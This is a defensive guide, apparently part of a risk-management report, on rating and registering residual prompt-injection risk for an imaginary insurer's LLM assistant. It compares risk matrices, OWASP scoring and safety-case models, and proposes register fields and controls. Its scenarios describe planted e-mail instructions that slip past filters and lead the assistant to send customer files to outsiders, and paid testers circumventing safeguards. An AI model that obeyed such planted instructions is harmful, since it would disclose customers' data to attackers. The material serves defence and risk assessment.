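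The bands also hide the effect of a control. If the insurer halved its miss rate, it would have three disclosures a year instead of six and save an expected $150,000. The score would still be 9, so a team that judges filters by changes in the score would conclude that the improvement had no effect. The likelihood score would drop to 2 only if the miss rate fell below about 1.7%.

Multiplying likelihood by impact has no clear meaning either. Scores from 1 to 5 form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the levels but not the distances between them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that arithmetic on such a scale is undefined and lists several ways people number the same five levels, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The choice of numbering can reverse a ranking. Under the first numbering, a risk with the lowest likelihood and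 highest impact scores 1 × 5 = 5, below a risk at levels two and three, which scores 2 × 3 = 6. Under the second, the same risks score 16 and 8.

Adding the scores would make more sense than multiplying them, because each of the insurer's bands is ten times the one below, and adding exponents multiplies the underlying numbers. Adding would still rank the two risks in the example above in the wrong order, with sums of 6 for the disclosures and 7 for the wrong advice.

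### The OWASP method

The Risk Rating Methodology from OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security, has an assessor score eight factors for likelihood and eight for impact, each from 0 to 9. Four of the likelihood factors describe the attackers (their skill, motive, opportunity and number), and four describe the weakness (how easy it is to find, how easy it is to exploit, how widely known it is, and how likely the operator is to detect an attack). The impact factors cover technical impact, such as lost confidentiality, and business impact, such as financial damage. The assessor averages the scores for likelihood and for impact, rates each average as low (below 3), medium (3 to below 6) or high (6 and above), and uses the two ratings to look up the severity in a three-by-three table.

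*Mapping LLM Security Landscapes*, by Pankajakshan, Biswal and colleagues (2024), is an early application to language models. They rated an imaginary university assistant that answers questions from students and staff. For prompt injection, the eight likelihood scores average 6.75, which is high. Technical impact averages 3 and business impact 6, and the mean of those two is 4.5, a medium impact. For high likelihood and medium impact, the table gives an overall severity of high.

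Following OWASP's instructions would give a higher rating. OWASP tells assessors to use business impact instead of technical impact when they have good information on it. A business impact of 6 is high, and high likelihood with high impact is rated critical. The two ratings differ only because of the averaging, since the attack and the assistant are the same.

The method also poorly reflects a filter's effect. No factor corresponds to a miss rate, and the nearest is ease of exploit, which Pankajakshan and colleagues scored 5, for "easy". Suppose the university installed a filter so good that this score fell to 1, for "theoretical". The average likelihood would fall only from 6.75 to 6.25 and remain high, because the other seven scores would not change. If the method multiplied probabilities instead, a near-zero chance of the attack working would bring the whole risk close to zero.

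Pankajakshan and colleagues point out that better filters lower the likelihood of a successful attack but not its impact. This applies to the insurer, because each remaining disclosure still costs $50,000 even if the insurer halves its miss rate.

OWASP's page now opens with a disclaimer that mentions years of debate over how to weight attackers' skill and refers readers to more mature methods. The method is still useful as a checklist, since a team going through the factors may notice, for example, that nobody reviews its logs. OWASP considers it fine in many settings to review the factors and simply note the answers.

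### Criticism and defence of matrices

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox argued that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, for example less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks and a higher rating to the smaller of two, and different people can rate the same risk in opposite ways. Cox also argued that an organisation cannot allocate its spending effectively based on the categories alone.

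Cox's most serious criticism is that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequent events tend to be mild and severe events rare. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 dividing low from high. A risk that is low on both is rated "low", and a risk that is high on one is rated "medium". Suppose also that frequency and severity always add up to 0.75. A risk with 0.375 on both scales is rated low, and its true size, frequency times severity, is 0.14. A risk with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 is rated medium, but its true size is only 0.035. Every medium risk is at most as large as the smallest low risk, so someone who dealt with the highest-rated risks first would start with the smaller ones.

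This pattern is common, partly because organisations work hardest to prevent their worst events. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) looked for the problem in Canadian data on twelve infection hazards from blood transfusion. Frequency and severity correlated at −0.81, and the "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix still separated the real hazards it rated low from those it rated medium. They produced a reversal only by adding invented hazards that followed the trend in the data. They concluded that Cox was right in theory, that the practical effect was limited in their case, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

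Defenders of risk matrices usually say they suit risks with little data. Vatanpour and colleagues offer no alternative for risks whose frequency and severity nobody knows in advance. Laessoe, a risk consultant who has often criticised matrices, accepts them for new risks that a company has not yet analysed. A matrix also gives people from different departments something to discuss, which probability distributions may not.

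This defence is weaker than it looks, because scoring a risk on the matrix already requires numerical estimates. An assessor who chooses a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 3 has estimated that the event will happen 1 to 10 times a year and cost $10,000 to $100,000 each time. Multiplying the ends of those ranges gives $10,000 to $1 million a year, and takes no more data than the matrix did. The same calculation for the wrong advice gives $100,000 to $10 million. The two ranges overlap too much to rank the risks, which is the right conclusion from so little information. The estimates therefore don't support the ranking implied by the scores of 9 and 12.

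A team that keeps using a risk matrix can at least define its levels clearly. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (EFSA is the European Food Safety Authority) cites a 2013 finding that individuals using risk matrices reached vastly different ratings. It asks for an unambiguous, preferably numerical, definition of each output level. Wolters Kluwer would prefer that teams spend their time mapping accident scenarios and checking the critical controls instead of debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4. The insurer's team has little reason to use a matrix for its filters, because it has a measured miss rate and can count blocked attacks.

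### From attacker effort to a risk figure

The insurer's calculation treats an attack as one e-mail that either works or fails. Some misuse takes much longer, such as a harmful project that requires weeks of help from a model. Filters may then matter mostly because they slow the person down. Clymer and colleagues, including staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), worked out how to turn that delay into a level of risk.

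Clymer and colleagues' 2025 paper gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases that rely on a model's inability to do harm from those that rely on controls. Clymer and colleagues assume the model is capable of harm, so their case must rely on safeguards. Their hypothetical developer wants to show that the assistant adds no more than a threshold, T, of expected harm. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it takes more than two weeks.

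The developer first measures the effort needed to get around the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such an attacker would need. Paid testers then try to get the assistant to fulfil them despite its safeguards, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). For each tester, this gives a curve of time spent against requests fulfilled. Banning the testers' accounts would interrupt the work and make the results erratic, so the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their totals. A separate team establishes how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts. The developer then combines and extrapolates the curves.

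The next step converts effort into harm. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a success, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t. Safeguards change only p(t). Let Q be the number of requests an attacker makes per day and E(r) the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Without safeguards, an attacker completes r requests in r/Q days. With them, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days.

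In an invented example, 100 people a year make an attempt, and anyone who completes 30 requests, at one a day, has a 5% chance of causing $10 million of damage. The safeguards add 60 days, and doing the same work without any assistant takes 120 days.

| | Days needed | People who persist that long | Expected successes a year | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 6 | 0.3 | $3 million |
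| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 40 | 2.0 | $20 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 10 | 0.5 | $5 million |

The safeguards deter 30 of the 40 people who would otherwise have got that far, and delay the other 10 by two months. The assistant adds $2 million of harm a year ($5 million minus $3 million). The developer compares this figure with T, and the assistant passes if T is $3 million.

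The testers' results supply only one of these inputs, the extra time E(r). Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the time people will invest and the chance of success without the assistant. They also estimate the chance of success with an unprotected assistant and the number of requests per day, helped by tests of what the model can do. If the experts had put the number of people willing to spend 90 days at 20 instead of 10, the added harm would be $7 million and the assistant would fail, even with the same test results. The wider argument also relies on expert judgement, for example that the set of requests represents what attackers would really ask.

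Experts can disagree widely about such inputs. In Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine cybersecurity specialists estimated how much AI would help attackers, discussed their differences, and estimated again. Their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for probabilities. In the formula above, a and D are such quantities, and a tenfold disagreement about either changes the result tenfold. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy and its parameters highly uncertain, though they consider an uncertain model generally more helpful than none. They suggest cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

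The estimated risk also has to stay below T after release, so the developer keeps testing and commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within a month if the estimate is heading above T. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a method that defeats the safeguards for every request suddenly appeared. In their example, the risk took three months to cross T, because attackers still had weeks of work to do.

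The insurer does not have that time, because one e-mail can lead to a disclosure within seconds. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem. The insurer can still copy the practice of setting a threshold before seeing the results and recording which inputs are measured and which are judged. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one of several ways to link test results to a release decision.

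### Harms that money measures badly

A disclosure that costs the insurer $50,000 may harm the customer far more than the insurer. Suppose the disclosed file contains the new address of a woman who has moved to escape a violent former partner. The insurer pays for an investigation, a letter and perhaps some compensation. If she is attacked, most of the harm won't appear in the insurer's accounts, and if she never makes a claim, the disclosure may cost the insurer less than average.

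Expected loss can be misleading for rare catastrophes. A one-in-10,000 chance each year of a $1 billion loss has an expected annual loss of $100,000, the same as two ordinary disclosures. The insurer can pay for two disclosures every year, but the single large loss might bankrupt it. Bankruptcy would also cap the insurer's own losses, so a calculation of those losses leaves out any harm to others beyond the cap. Ordinary testing can't establish a probability as small as one in 10,000 a year, so that figure would be someone's judgement.

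One alternative is to measure harm in its own units instead of in money. Clymer and colleagues, for example, allow T to be a number of deaths a year. Another is to limit how often the event may happen, regardless of how much loss it would cause. Murray, Barrett and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator, which requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

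Teams can also rate injury on a separate scale. One that Vatanpour and colleagues adapted from Britain's National Health Service runs from injuries that need little or no treatment to death, irreversible harm or effects on many patients. For the most extreme events, Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe a matrix with severity levels from marginal to globally catastrophic and likelihood bands that span orders of magnitude. It has the weaknesses of other matrices described above, but it keeps catastrophic outcomes from being hidden in an average.

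Averaging impact scores can understate the risk of a death even when a team has scored it. OWASP suggests that a military application might add a factor for loss of life. In OWASP's worked example, the four business factors score 1, 2, 1 and 5, which average 2.25, a low impact. Adding a fifth factor with the maximum score of 9 raises the average only to 3.6, so a fatal outcome would count as a medium impact. A team that adds such a factor should base the impact rating on the highest score instead of the average.

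The insurer could combine these approaches by keeping the $300,000 for ordinary disclosures and setting a separate limit of one disclosure in ten years for files that could put someone in physical danger. If every attacker were after such a file, the insurer would face 12,000 attempts in that time, so the limit would be one success in 12,000 attempts. By the rule of three, supporting that rate through testing alone would take about 36,000 test attempts with no successes.

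## What a residual-risk register records

The insurer's estimate of $300,000 a year depends on a particular test, a particular filter and several assumptions. Anyone who opens the risk register next spring will need to find them. A hurried team might leave only this:

*Prompt injection: mitigated by filter.*

The entry names a type of attack and a type of product. It omits what the attack could do to the insurer, which text the filter checks, how much the filter misses and who is responsible for the rest. "Mitigated" also suggests the matter is closed, although an estimated six disclosures a year remain.

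### The NIST template

The NIST report by Quinn and colleagues, which replaced a 2020 edition in December 2025, includes a register template with twelve columns. Four identify the risk (an ID, a priority, a description and a category), and three rate its likelihood, impact and exposure, which combines the first two. The other five record the type, cost and description of the response, the risk owner and the current status.

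The template records a risk only as it stands before the planned response. It has no columns for the controls already running, the evidence that they work or the risk left after the response. Quinn and colleagues do allow an organisation to add a second rating for the risk left after the response, and a target to compare it with. They also suggest keeping the assumptions, people involved and dates for each entry in a separate risk detail record, so that the register stays short. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample record.

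Missing columns in a register matter more for an LLM filter than for most controls, because a filter's miss rate can change whenever the supplier updates it or attackers change their wording. A register that covers filters needs ten fields: the threat, the affected path, the current controls, dated evidence that they work, the reason risk remains, the ratings before and after controls, the next control, the owner, the due date and the decision.

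### Threat and affected path

"Prompt injection" is too broad to rate as a single risk. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a stakeholder who says "I'm worried about floods". Analysis can start only when this worry is restated as a scenario, such as a hurricane that floods the data centre, damages file servers and costs the business revenue. At the insurer, prompt injection might lead to a disclosed customer file or a false answer to a claims handler, which need separate entries because their likelihoods and costs differ.

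One method for writing such scenarios comes from a framework for AI agents developed by GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) builds each risk from an element, a failure mode and a hazard. The element is the part of the system where the risk starts. It can be a component such as the model or its memory, a design feature such as access controls, or a capability, meaning something the agent can do on its own. The three failure modes are the agent failing by itself, an outsider manipulating it, and a tool or resource malfunctioning. The hazard is the resulting harm, such as a data breach or the spread of false information.

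In the insurer's case, an outsider manipulates the assistant's ability to read files and causes a data breach. Khoo and colleagues warn that some combinations make no sense, and suggest keeping only risks that research or real cases support. They prefer to start from capabilities rather than individual tools because many tools do the same job. If the insurer changes its e-mail software, the entry about sending e-mail still applies.

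The insurer's disclosure requires two capabilities, reading customer records and sending e-mail. A team that assessed each one separately could miss what they make possible together. Khoo and colleagues identify such interactions as a common source of residual risk. Quinn and colleagues suggest a separate entry for combinations, such as a website and a help desk failing at the same time.

The next field is the affected path, the route that the harmful text or action takes through the system. Without this field, readers are likely to assume that the filter covers every route. A manager who saw "output filter" in the insurer's register could reasonably think the filter checks outgoing e-mail, when it checks only the reply on the claims handler's screen.

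llmshieldr's *Threat Model* is a small published example of how to describe paths. It documents a guardrail package for R, a programming language used in statistics. It lists six boundaries that text crosses, including retrieved documents entering the prompt and tool calls that can affect files or accounts. It then separates what the package covers from what it covers partly and what it leaves out. For example, the package can scan the text of a tool call, but this does not replace authorisation or a way to undo the action.

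The insurer could use the same three headings for its own paths. The document is not a register, though, because it has no ratings, owners, dates or chosen next control. It also describes what the package can do, but only the team that installed it knows which checks are on.

### Present controls and the evidence for them

A register needs to record each filter's version as well as its product name, because the two versions of PromptGuard compared earlier had very different miss rates.

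The entry should give the filter's version, its threshold, the paths it is attached to and whether traffic continues when it fails. If the filter is an LLM judge, the entry should also include the prompt that tells the judge what to block, since changing that prompt can change the miss rate as much as switching to another product. The entry should also give the main model's version, because the model's own resistance helps determine how many missed items lead to harm, and a supplier may replace the model without changing the filter.

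This field should list only controls that are already in place, not planned ones. If the insurer listed an approval step it had not built yet, the register would understate the company's current risk.

The register records evidence in a separate field because a control can be present without working. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its voluntary framework for managing AI risk, includes documented test sets and metrics among its outcomes. For a filter, the register should give the test set and version, the number of harmful items, the number missed and the false-block rate. It should also record how many attempts the testers made on each item and whether they could adapt their attempts to what they saw. The counts are needed because a 10% miss rate could come from 2 misses in 20 items or 200 in 2,000, and the first is far weaker evidence.

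The date shows whether the evidence still applies. Suppose the insurer tested its filters on 14 September and the supplier released a new version on 1 October. The 10% then describes a filter the insurer no longer runs. The new version may be better, but the team will not know until it repeats the test. Without a recorded date and version number, nobody would notice the mismatch.

NIST's framework also calls for documenting the risks that an organisation will not or cannot measure. The insurer has tested its filters with a fixed set of items, but not against attackers who adapt. If the entry leaves that out, a reader may assume the 10% also applies to those attackers.

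### Why the risk remains

This field explains how harm can still happen despite the current controls. It matters because risks with the same rating can need different responses. If the insurer's filter was switched off on one path, the insurer would need to switch it on there, but if the filter ran and missed the item, the insurer would need a better filter or another kind of control.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has published a large set of such explanations. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, list 40 threats to AI systems in a table intended mainly for security and AI specialists. For each threat, they describe the concern and select controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. They sort these controls by four system elements:

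- the environment, which covers networks, computing and storage
- the AI platform, which covers the application, the AI software and the operating system
- the AI model
- the AI data, which they define as data for training and tuning models

Each row ends with a written statement of residual risk and an identifier from ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Prompt injection has two rows, which share the identifier AML.T0051:

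| System element | Controls for indirect injection | Controls for direct injection |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | None | Access enforcement |
| AI platform | Least privilege, review of audit records, access restrictions for changes, malicious code protection, system monitoring, input validation | Access enforcement, malicious code protection, system monitoring, input validation |
| AI model | None | None |
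| AI data | None | None |

An input filter is closest to input validation. Neither row includes a control specifically for checking the model's output. The AI data cells are empty partly because of how AI data is defined, since the claim files that the insurer's assistant retrieves are not training data.

The two rows have the same statement of residual risk, which contains two points. The first is that attackers can plant text in any source the organisation does not control, so "there is a limit to how effective the controls can be". The second is that the model's logic is hard to inspect and may contain unknown flaws, which harmless-looking prompts could exploit. Both points apply to the insurer, but they would apply equally with a miss rate of 1% or 50%. The first also fits indirect injection better than direct injection, where the instruction comes from the user.

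In 21 of the 40 rows, the residual-risk statement refers the reader to another row for more controls or concerns. Eight of these references lead to the row on insider threats, whose statement is that controls cannot completely eliminate the risk. The rows on sensitive data exposure and on missing updates refer to each other. A team that copied one of these statements into its register would have an incomplete entry, and would still have to decide which of the other row's controls it needs.

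The table also has no likelihoods and does not rank the threats. A few statements indicate roughly how much risk remains. For example, according to the one for power-supply attacks, little residual risk should remain after proper planning. Most of the others could describe either a large or a small risk.

In the row on inputs designed to fool a model, Kressel and colleagues mention forms that go straight through without a gatekeeper at the IRS, the US tax agency. This detail may be left over from an assessment of one particular system, but it is useful because it identifies where a check is missing. The insurer's entry should be just as specific: "The filters missed 20 of 200 test items, and nothing checks the e-mails that the assistant sends." A better filter could reduce the misses, and a control on the e-mail tool could cover the unchecked e-mails.

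SAFE-AI is still a good starting list. The insurer can use it to check for overlooked threats and to link its register entries to controls that auditors already know. The insurer then has to write its own reasons and add the ratings.

### Ratings before and after controls

Without the filters, all 1,200 hostile items a year would get through. The team estimates that one in 20 of the items that get through now leads to a disclosure. At that rate, the insurer would have 60 disclosures a year and lose $3 million, compared with six disclosures and $300,000 with the filters. The $3 million is a rough figure because the filters stop the more obvious attacks, and the model may resist those more easily than the subtle ones that get through now.

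The register needs both ratings. A manager looking for savings who saw only the $300,000 would not know that removing the filters might cost another $2.7 million a year. If the register listed only the $3 million, the disclosures would stay at the top of the list however well the filters worked, and the team might neglect larger remaining risks elsewhere.

The third figure is the target, which the owner needs to judge whether the actual residual risk is low enough. Quinn and colleagues quote COSO's rule that the actual residual risk should be no higher than the target.

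Khoo and colleagues rate impact and likelihood on five-point scales and give a written reason for each score. Their first example is a hypothetical agent that searches the web and writes research reports. They give prompt injection through malicious websites a 4 for impact, because a manipulated agent could cause harm beyond the system itself. They give it a 5 for likelihood, because the attack has worked in several real cases and the attacker needs no access to the system. Later reviewers can check whether these reasons still hold instead of arguing about the number.

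The organisation then sets a relevance threshold, and only risks that reach it require explicit mitigation. For the research agent, the threshold is 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and a risk must meet both. According to the main text, this leaves 10 relevant risks out of 38 applicable ones, with 17 associated controls. The second example, a coding agent for people with no technical training, can run code and change system settings. Its likelihood threshold is lower, at 3, which leaves 25 relevant risks out of 48 applicable ones.

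These counts illustrate the method, but they do not match the rest of the paper. The published register contains 46 risks, fewer than the 48 reported to apply to the coding agent. The appendix on the research agent has 28 assessments, nine of them marked as relevant, but only three of those nine are among the ten in the main text. Two of the ten ID numbers do not appear in the register, so the register may have changed after the examples were written. An insurer's register can stop matching its reports in the same way, which is a good reason to put a version number on both.

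A threshold can also exclude a risk because the current controls have reduced it. On the scales from the previous section, the insurer's disclosures score 4 for likelihood before the filters and 3 after them, and 3 for impact both times. At the research agent's threshold, the risk is relevant before the filters and irrelevant after them. If the team applied the threshold to the second rating, it would stop looking for further controls with $300,000 a year still at stake.

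Similarly, in the research-agent example, using an untrusted or compromised model scores only 1 for likelihood because the agent already uses verified models from trusted providers. The risk then counts as not relevant and needs no explicit mitigation, although its score depends on a control. If someone later switched to a cheaper model from an unknown source, the score would no longer hold. Recording the control and both ratings would make that dependence clear.

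A likelihood threshold works poorly for rare, severe harms. For the research agent, a risk with a likelihood of 3 would not be relevant, even if it had the maximum impact of 5. The insurer could avoid this by keeping every risk above a certain impact in the register, whatever its likelihood.

### Next control, owner, due date and decision

GovTech's *Controls for agentic systems* advises teams to state what action to take, on what, by whom and by when, in a form that someone can check. For the next control, the entry "A claims handler approves every e-mail that carries customer data to an outside address" meets most of that standard, and the owner and due date complete it. "Improve filtering" is a poor entry because nobody could tell when it was finished.

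GovTech sorts controls into three levels. A team must adopt Level 0 (cardinal) controls as they are, and should adopt Level 1 (standard) controls or adapt them sensibly. Level 2 (best practice) controls are worth considering, especially for high-risk systems. For prompt injection through websites, Level 0 includes using an input guardrail and using a structured search interface instead of collecting raw web pages. Level 1 includes prioritizing results from verified, high-quality sites.

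The levels indicate how strongly GovTech expects a team to use a control, not how much risk the control removes. An input guardrail is at Level 0, yet GovTech warns that guardrails trained on past attacks may fail against new ones. It lists three other common sources of residual risk: interactions between capabilities, human factors such as stolen passwords or configuration mistakes, and features of a field, such as medicine or finance, that general controls do not address. A team could adopt every recommended control and still have a large risk left. Khoo and colleagues say that teams should evaluate the remaining risk, but neither of their worked examples rates it after the new controls, and they acknowledge that they have not yet tested the framework empirically.

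GovTech also allows a register to include a risk with no known effective control. If every entry needed a control, the register would leave out some of the newest risks, and a team could approve a system without considering them. Including them forces the team to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For these risks, the insurer should write "none known" and the date someone last looked for a control, because a blank field could also mean that nobody has looked yet.

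The owner needs the authority to accept the risk or pay to reduce it. Quinn and colleagues separate this person from the risk manager, who may run and monitor the response. At the insurer, an engineer can adjust the filter's threshold but cannot decide that the company will tolerate six disclosures a year. If the register named the engineer as owner, no one would be responsible for making that decision. Naming a whole department causes a similar problem, because each person in it can assume someone else is handling the risk.

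The person who fills in the form need not be the owner. Khoo and colleagues suggest that developers declare their system's capabilities, risks and controls on a simple form, which a central governance team checks. This gives the organisation records it can compare across all its systems, and lets someone outside the project question a favourable rating.

NIST's template has no column for a due date, though the risk detail record can include completion dates and the date of the next assessment. For an open risk, the due date should be in the register itself, because an entry marked "in progress" could otherwise stay that way for a year without anyone noticing the cost. The insurer expects to lose $25,000 for each month that the disclosures continue at their present rate.

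The last field records how the organisation decides to respond to the risk. Under Manage 1.2 of NIST's framework, an organisation prioritises its documented risks by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available. Under Manage 1.3, it develops, plans and documents responses to the high-priority ones, which can include mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting the risk. For the insurer, these responses could mean, respectively, adding an approval step, buying insurance, removing the assistant's ability to send e-mail, or continuing as now.

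Since Manage 1.3 covers only high-priority risks, a team could follow it and leave the decision blank for the others. Kressel and colleagues include "ignore" among the things an organisation can do with residual risk, and leaving the field blank has much the same effect. Accepting a risk means that someone with authority has reviewed it and agreed to it, so the register should record even a small risk as accepted. The acceptance process determines who may sign and when the agreement expires.

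### Adding up what remains

Under NIST's next outcome, Manage 1.4, an organisation documents residual risks to "downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users". NIST defines residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Whether this matches the ordinary definition depends on what "unmitigated" means.

Suppose the insurer has only two risks. The disclosures cost an expected $300,000 a year with the filters running, and the wrong advice about policies costs an expected $144,000 with no control in place. If "unmitigated" describes only risks that have no control, the total is $144,000. If it describes the part of every risk that controls fail to remove, the total is $444,000, which matches the ordinary definition.

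NIST probably intends the second meaning. Another outcome in the framework, Measure 2.6, requires that a system's residual risk stay within the organisation's tolerance, which would make little sense if adding any filter reduced the figure to zero. But the wording also suggests the first meaning, and a team could easily adopt it, as the insurer's one-line entry shows, where writing "mitigated by filter" removes $300,000 a year from the total.

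The word "sum" is also a problem. Expected losses in dollars can be added, but scores from 1 to 5 cannot, and neither can dollars and injuries. Even dollar totals are correct only if the entries do not overlap. SAFE-AI has separate rows for indirect prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving an AI component more access or freedom than it needs. One customer file sent to a fraudster could fall under all three. If the insurer entered $300,000 under each, it would report $900,000 for the same six disclosures.

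Manage 1.4 also covers too few people for the insurer's purposes. The assistant's end users are claims handlers and other staff, but a disclosure harms a customer who may never have used the assistant. Other parts of the framework cover harm to individuals and communities, and NIST is revising the whole document. In the meantime, the insurer should state in each entry who would be harmed.

### The insurer's entry in full

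The names, dates and version numbers here are invented, like the insurer itself. The figures come from the earlier calculations.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | An outsider sends an e-mail containing an instruction. The model follows it, and the assistant e-mails a customer's file to the outsider. The customer and the insurer bear the harm. |
| Affected path | Incoming e-mail, input filter, model, e-mail tool, outside address. No filter checks the outgoing e-mail. |
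| Present controls | Input and output filters, version 4.2, threshold 0.80. Traffic continues if they fail. Main model: version of 3 August 2026. Both ratings assume staff log-ins and the mail server's spam protection. |
| Evidence and date | 14 September 2026, test set 3, one attempt per item. The filters missed 20 of 200 hostile items (95% interval 6% to 15%) and blocked 1% of harmless ones. One of the 20 missed items led to a disclosure (0.1% to 25%). Not tested: attackers who adapt. |
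| Reason risk remains | The filters miss some instructions that resemble ordinary requests, and nothing checks e-mails that the assistant sends. |
| Rating before filters | 60 disclosures a year, $3 million. Likelihood 4, impact 3. Assumes that one in 20 hostile items would succeed. |
| Rating with filters | 6 disclosures a year, $300,000. Likelihood 3, impact 3. Uncertainty about the one-in-20 figure alone gives a range of $8,000 to $1.5 million. Target: not yet set. |
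| Next control | Proposed: a claims handler approves every e-mail that carries customer data to an outside address. The team has not yet compared this with other options. |
| Owner | R. Hale, head of claims |
| Due date | Comparison of options by 30 October 2026. Chosen control running by 15 December 2026. |
| Decision | Reduce the risk. Hale accepts the present level until 15 December 2026. |

Unlike the one-line version, this entry contains claims that someone can check. If the filter's settings page shows version 4.3, the evidence is out of date. If Hale has moved to another job, the risk has no owner. The entry also shows two gaps that the short version hid: the missing target and the lack of any test against attackers who adapt.

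The full test report and the 20 missed items belong in the risk detail record, which fewer people can read. A register often circulates widely within a company, and a list of items that get past the filters would help an attacker.

Files that could put a customer in physical danger need their own entry, with the same threat and path but a limit of one such disclosure in ten years. The evidence field should compare the team's 200 test items with the roughly 36,000 that this limit would require.

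## Matching each remaining threat to a next control

The insurer's register entry lists two reasons why customer files still reach outsiders: filters miss some injected instructions, and nothing checks outgoing e-mail. Both fall under "prompt injection", but they need different controls. A team should therefore choose its next control based on why the risk remains, not on the threat's name.

### Choosing by the reason

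If no filter covers a path, the team can add a check there or close the path. The insurer could check outgoing e-mail, or let the assistant write drafts that a person sends.

A second filter of the same kind will probably miss many of the items that the first one inspected and missed. The team needs a check that uses different information, or a limit on what a missed item can do.

If the harm doesn't show in the text, the control has to use information from outside it. For example, a filter can't tell from a customer's medical summary that the person requesting it works in the motor department, so the team needs access control. If the filter wasn't running, the team needs configuration checks and a system that fails closed. If the filter itself causes the harm, the team can tune it, give people a way to get blocked items released, or redesign the system to depend less on it.

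Three imaginary incidents show why a threat's name is a poor guide to the next control. In each, a planted instruction leads the assistant to send a customer's file to a stranger. In the first, no filter read the scanned attachment that contained the instruction. In the second, the filter scored the e-mail at 0.74, just under its threshold of 0.80. In the third, the filter timed out. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list the most useful controls for prompt injection as context isolation, instruction hierarchy (training a model to rank some instructions above others), detectors, least privilege, and verification of outputs and actions. The list is sensible, but it is the same for all three incidents, and a better detector would have helped only with the second.

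The rule has two limits. First, access control prevents only some of the harms that don't show in the text. The assistant also tells staff that a policy covers something it excludes. Access control doesn't help there, because those staff are allowed to ask. The filter lacks the policy wording, so the control has to supply it.

Second, some controls work whatever the reason. If the assistant could send e-mail only to the address on the customer's record, that limit would stop all three incidents at the same point. Knowing the reason matters most for controls on incoming text and least for controls on actions, so a limit on actions is the safer choice when the team can't establish the reason or finds several.

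David C gives similar advice in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. An LLM has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, and advises them to put more effort into fixed, non-LLM limits on what the system can do than into keeping hostile text out. If the remaining risk is intolerable, the task may not suit an LLM.

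### Limiting what the assistant can read

With a permission check before retrieval, the application looks up the employee's rights and then searches only the documents she may open. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang want the check to come first because a forbidden document should not influence the results. The insurer has to plan for this when it builds the index. FINOS warns that detailed access controls are hard to apply inside a database of embeddings, so each passage needs a permission label before it is converted to an embedding, and the label has to stay with it.

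The check will leave some answers incomplete, and the assistant can't always explain why. Telling the motor department "there is a medical claim you may not see" discloses part of what the check protects.

The check is also weaker when the user's rights are broad. If a medical claims handler can open every medical file, an instruction planted in her mail could make the assistant open any of them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) sets the user's rights as the maximum for an agent and recommends giving the agent fewer where possible. The insurer could limit each session to the claim the handler has open, but she could then no longer ask the assistant to compare two claims.

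Redaction removes or masks details before text reaches the model, the index or the logs. It works best on items with a fixed format, such as account numbers. It can't reliably remove facts that identify someone only in context, such as "the village's only dentist". It also removes details that staff need. For example, if the software masks account numbers, a handler can't ask which account received a payment.

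For passwords and other secrets, the better control is to keep them away from the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to treat prompts as configuration that an attacker may recover, not as secure storage. The password for the insurer's mail server belongs in the software that runs the e-mail tool, so that the model never receives it.

### Checking answers against their sources

Neither permission checks nor redaction stops the wrong advice about policies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a comparable case, a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from their leaflets. In one design, the chatbot points to the part of the leaflet behind each answer so that users can check it, but the answer may still be wrong. In a stricter design, the chatbot shows only the relevant passages, word for word. This makes it less flexible, and a manipulated search could still leave out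 a warning.

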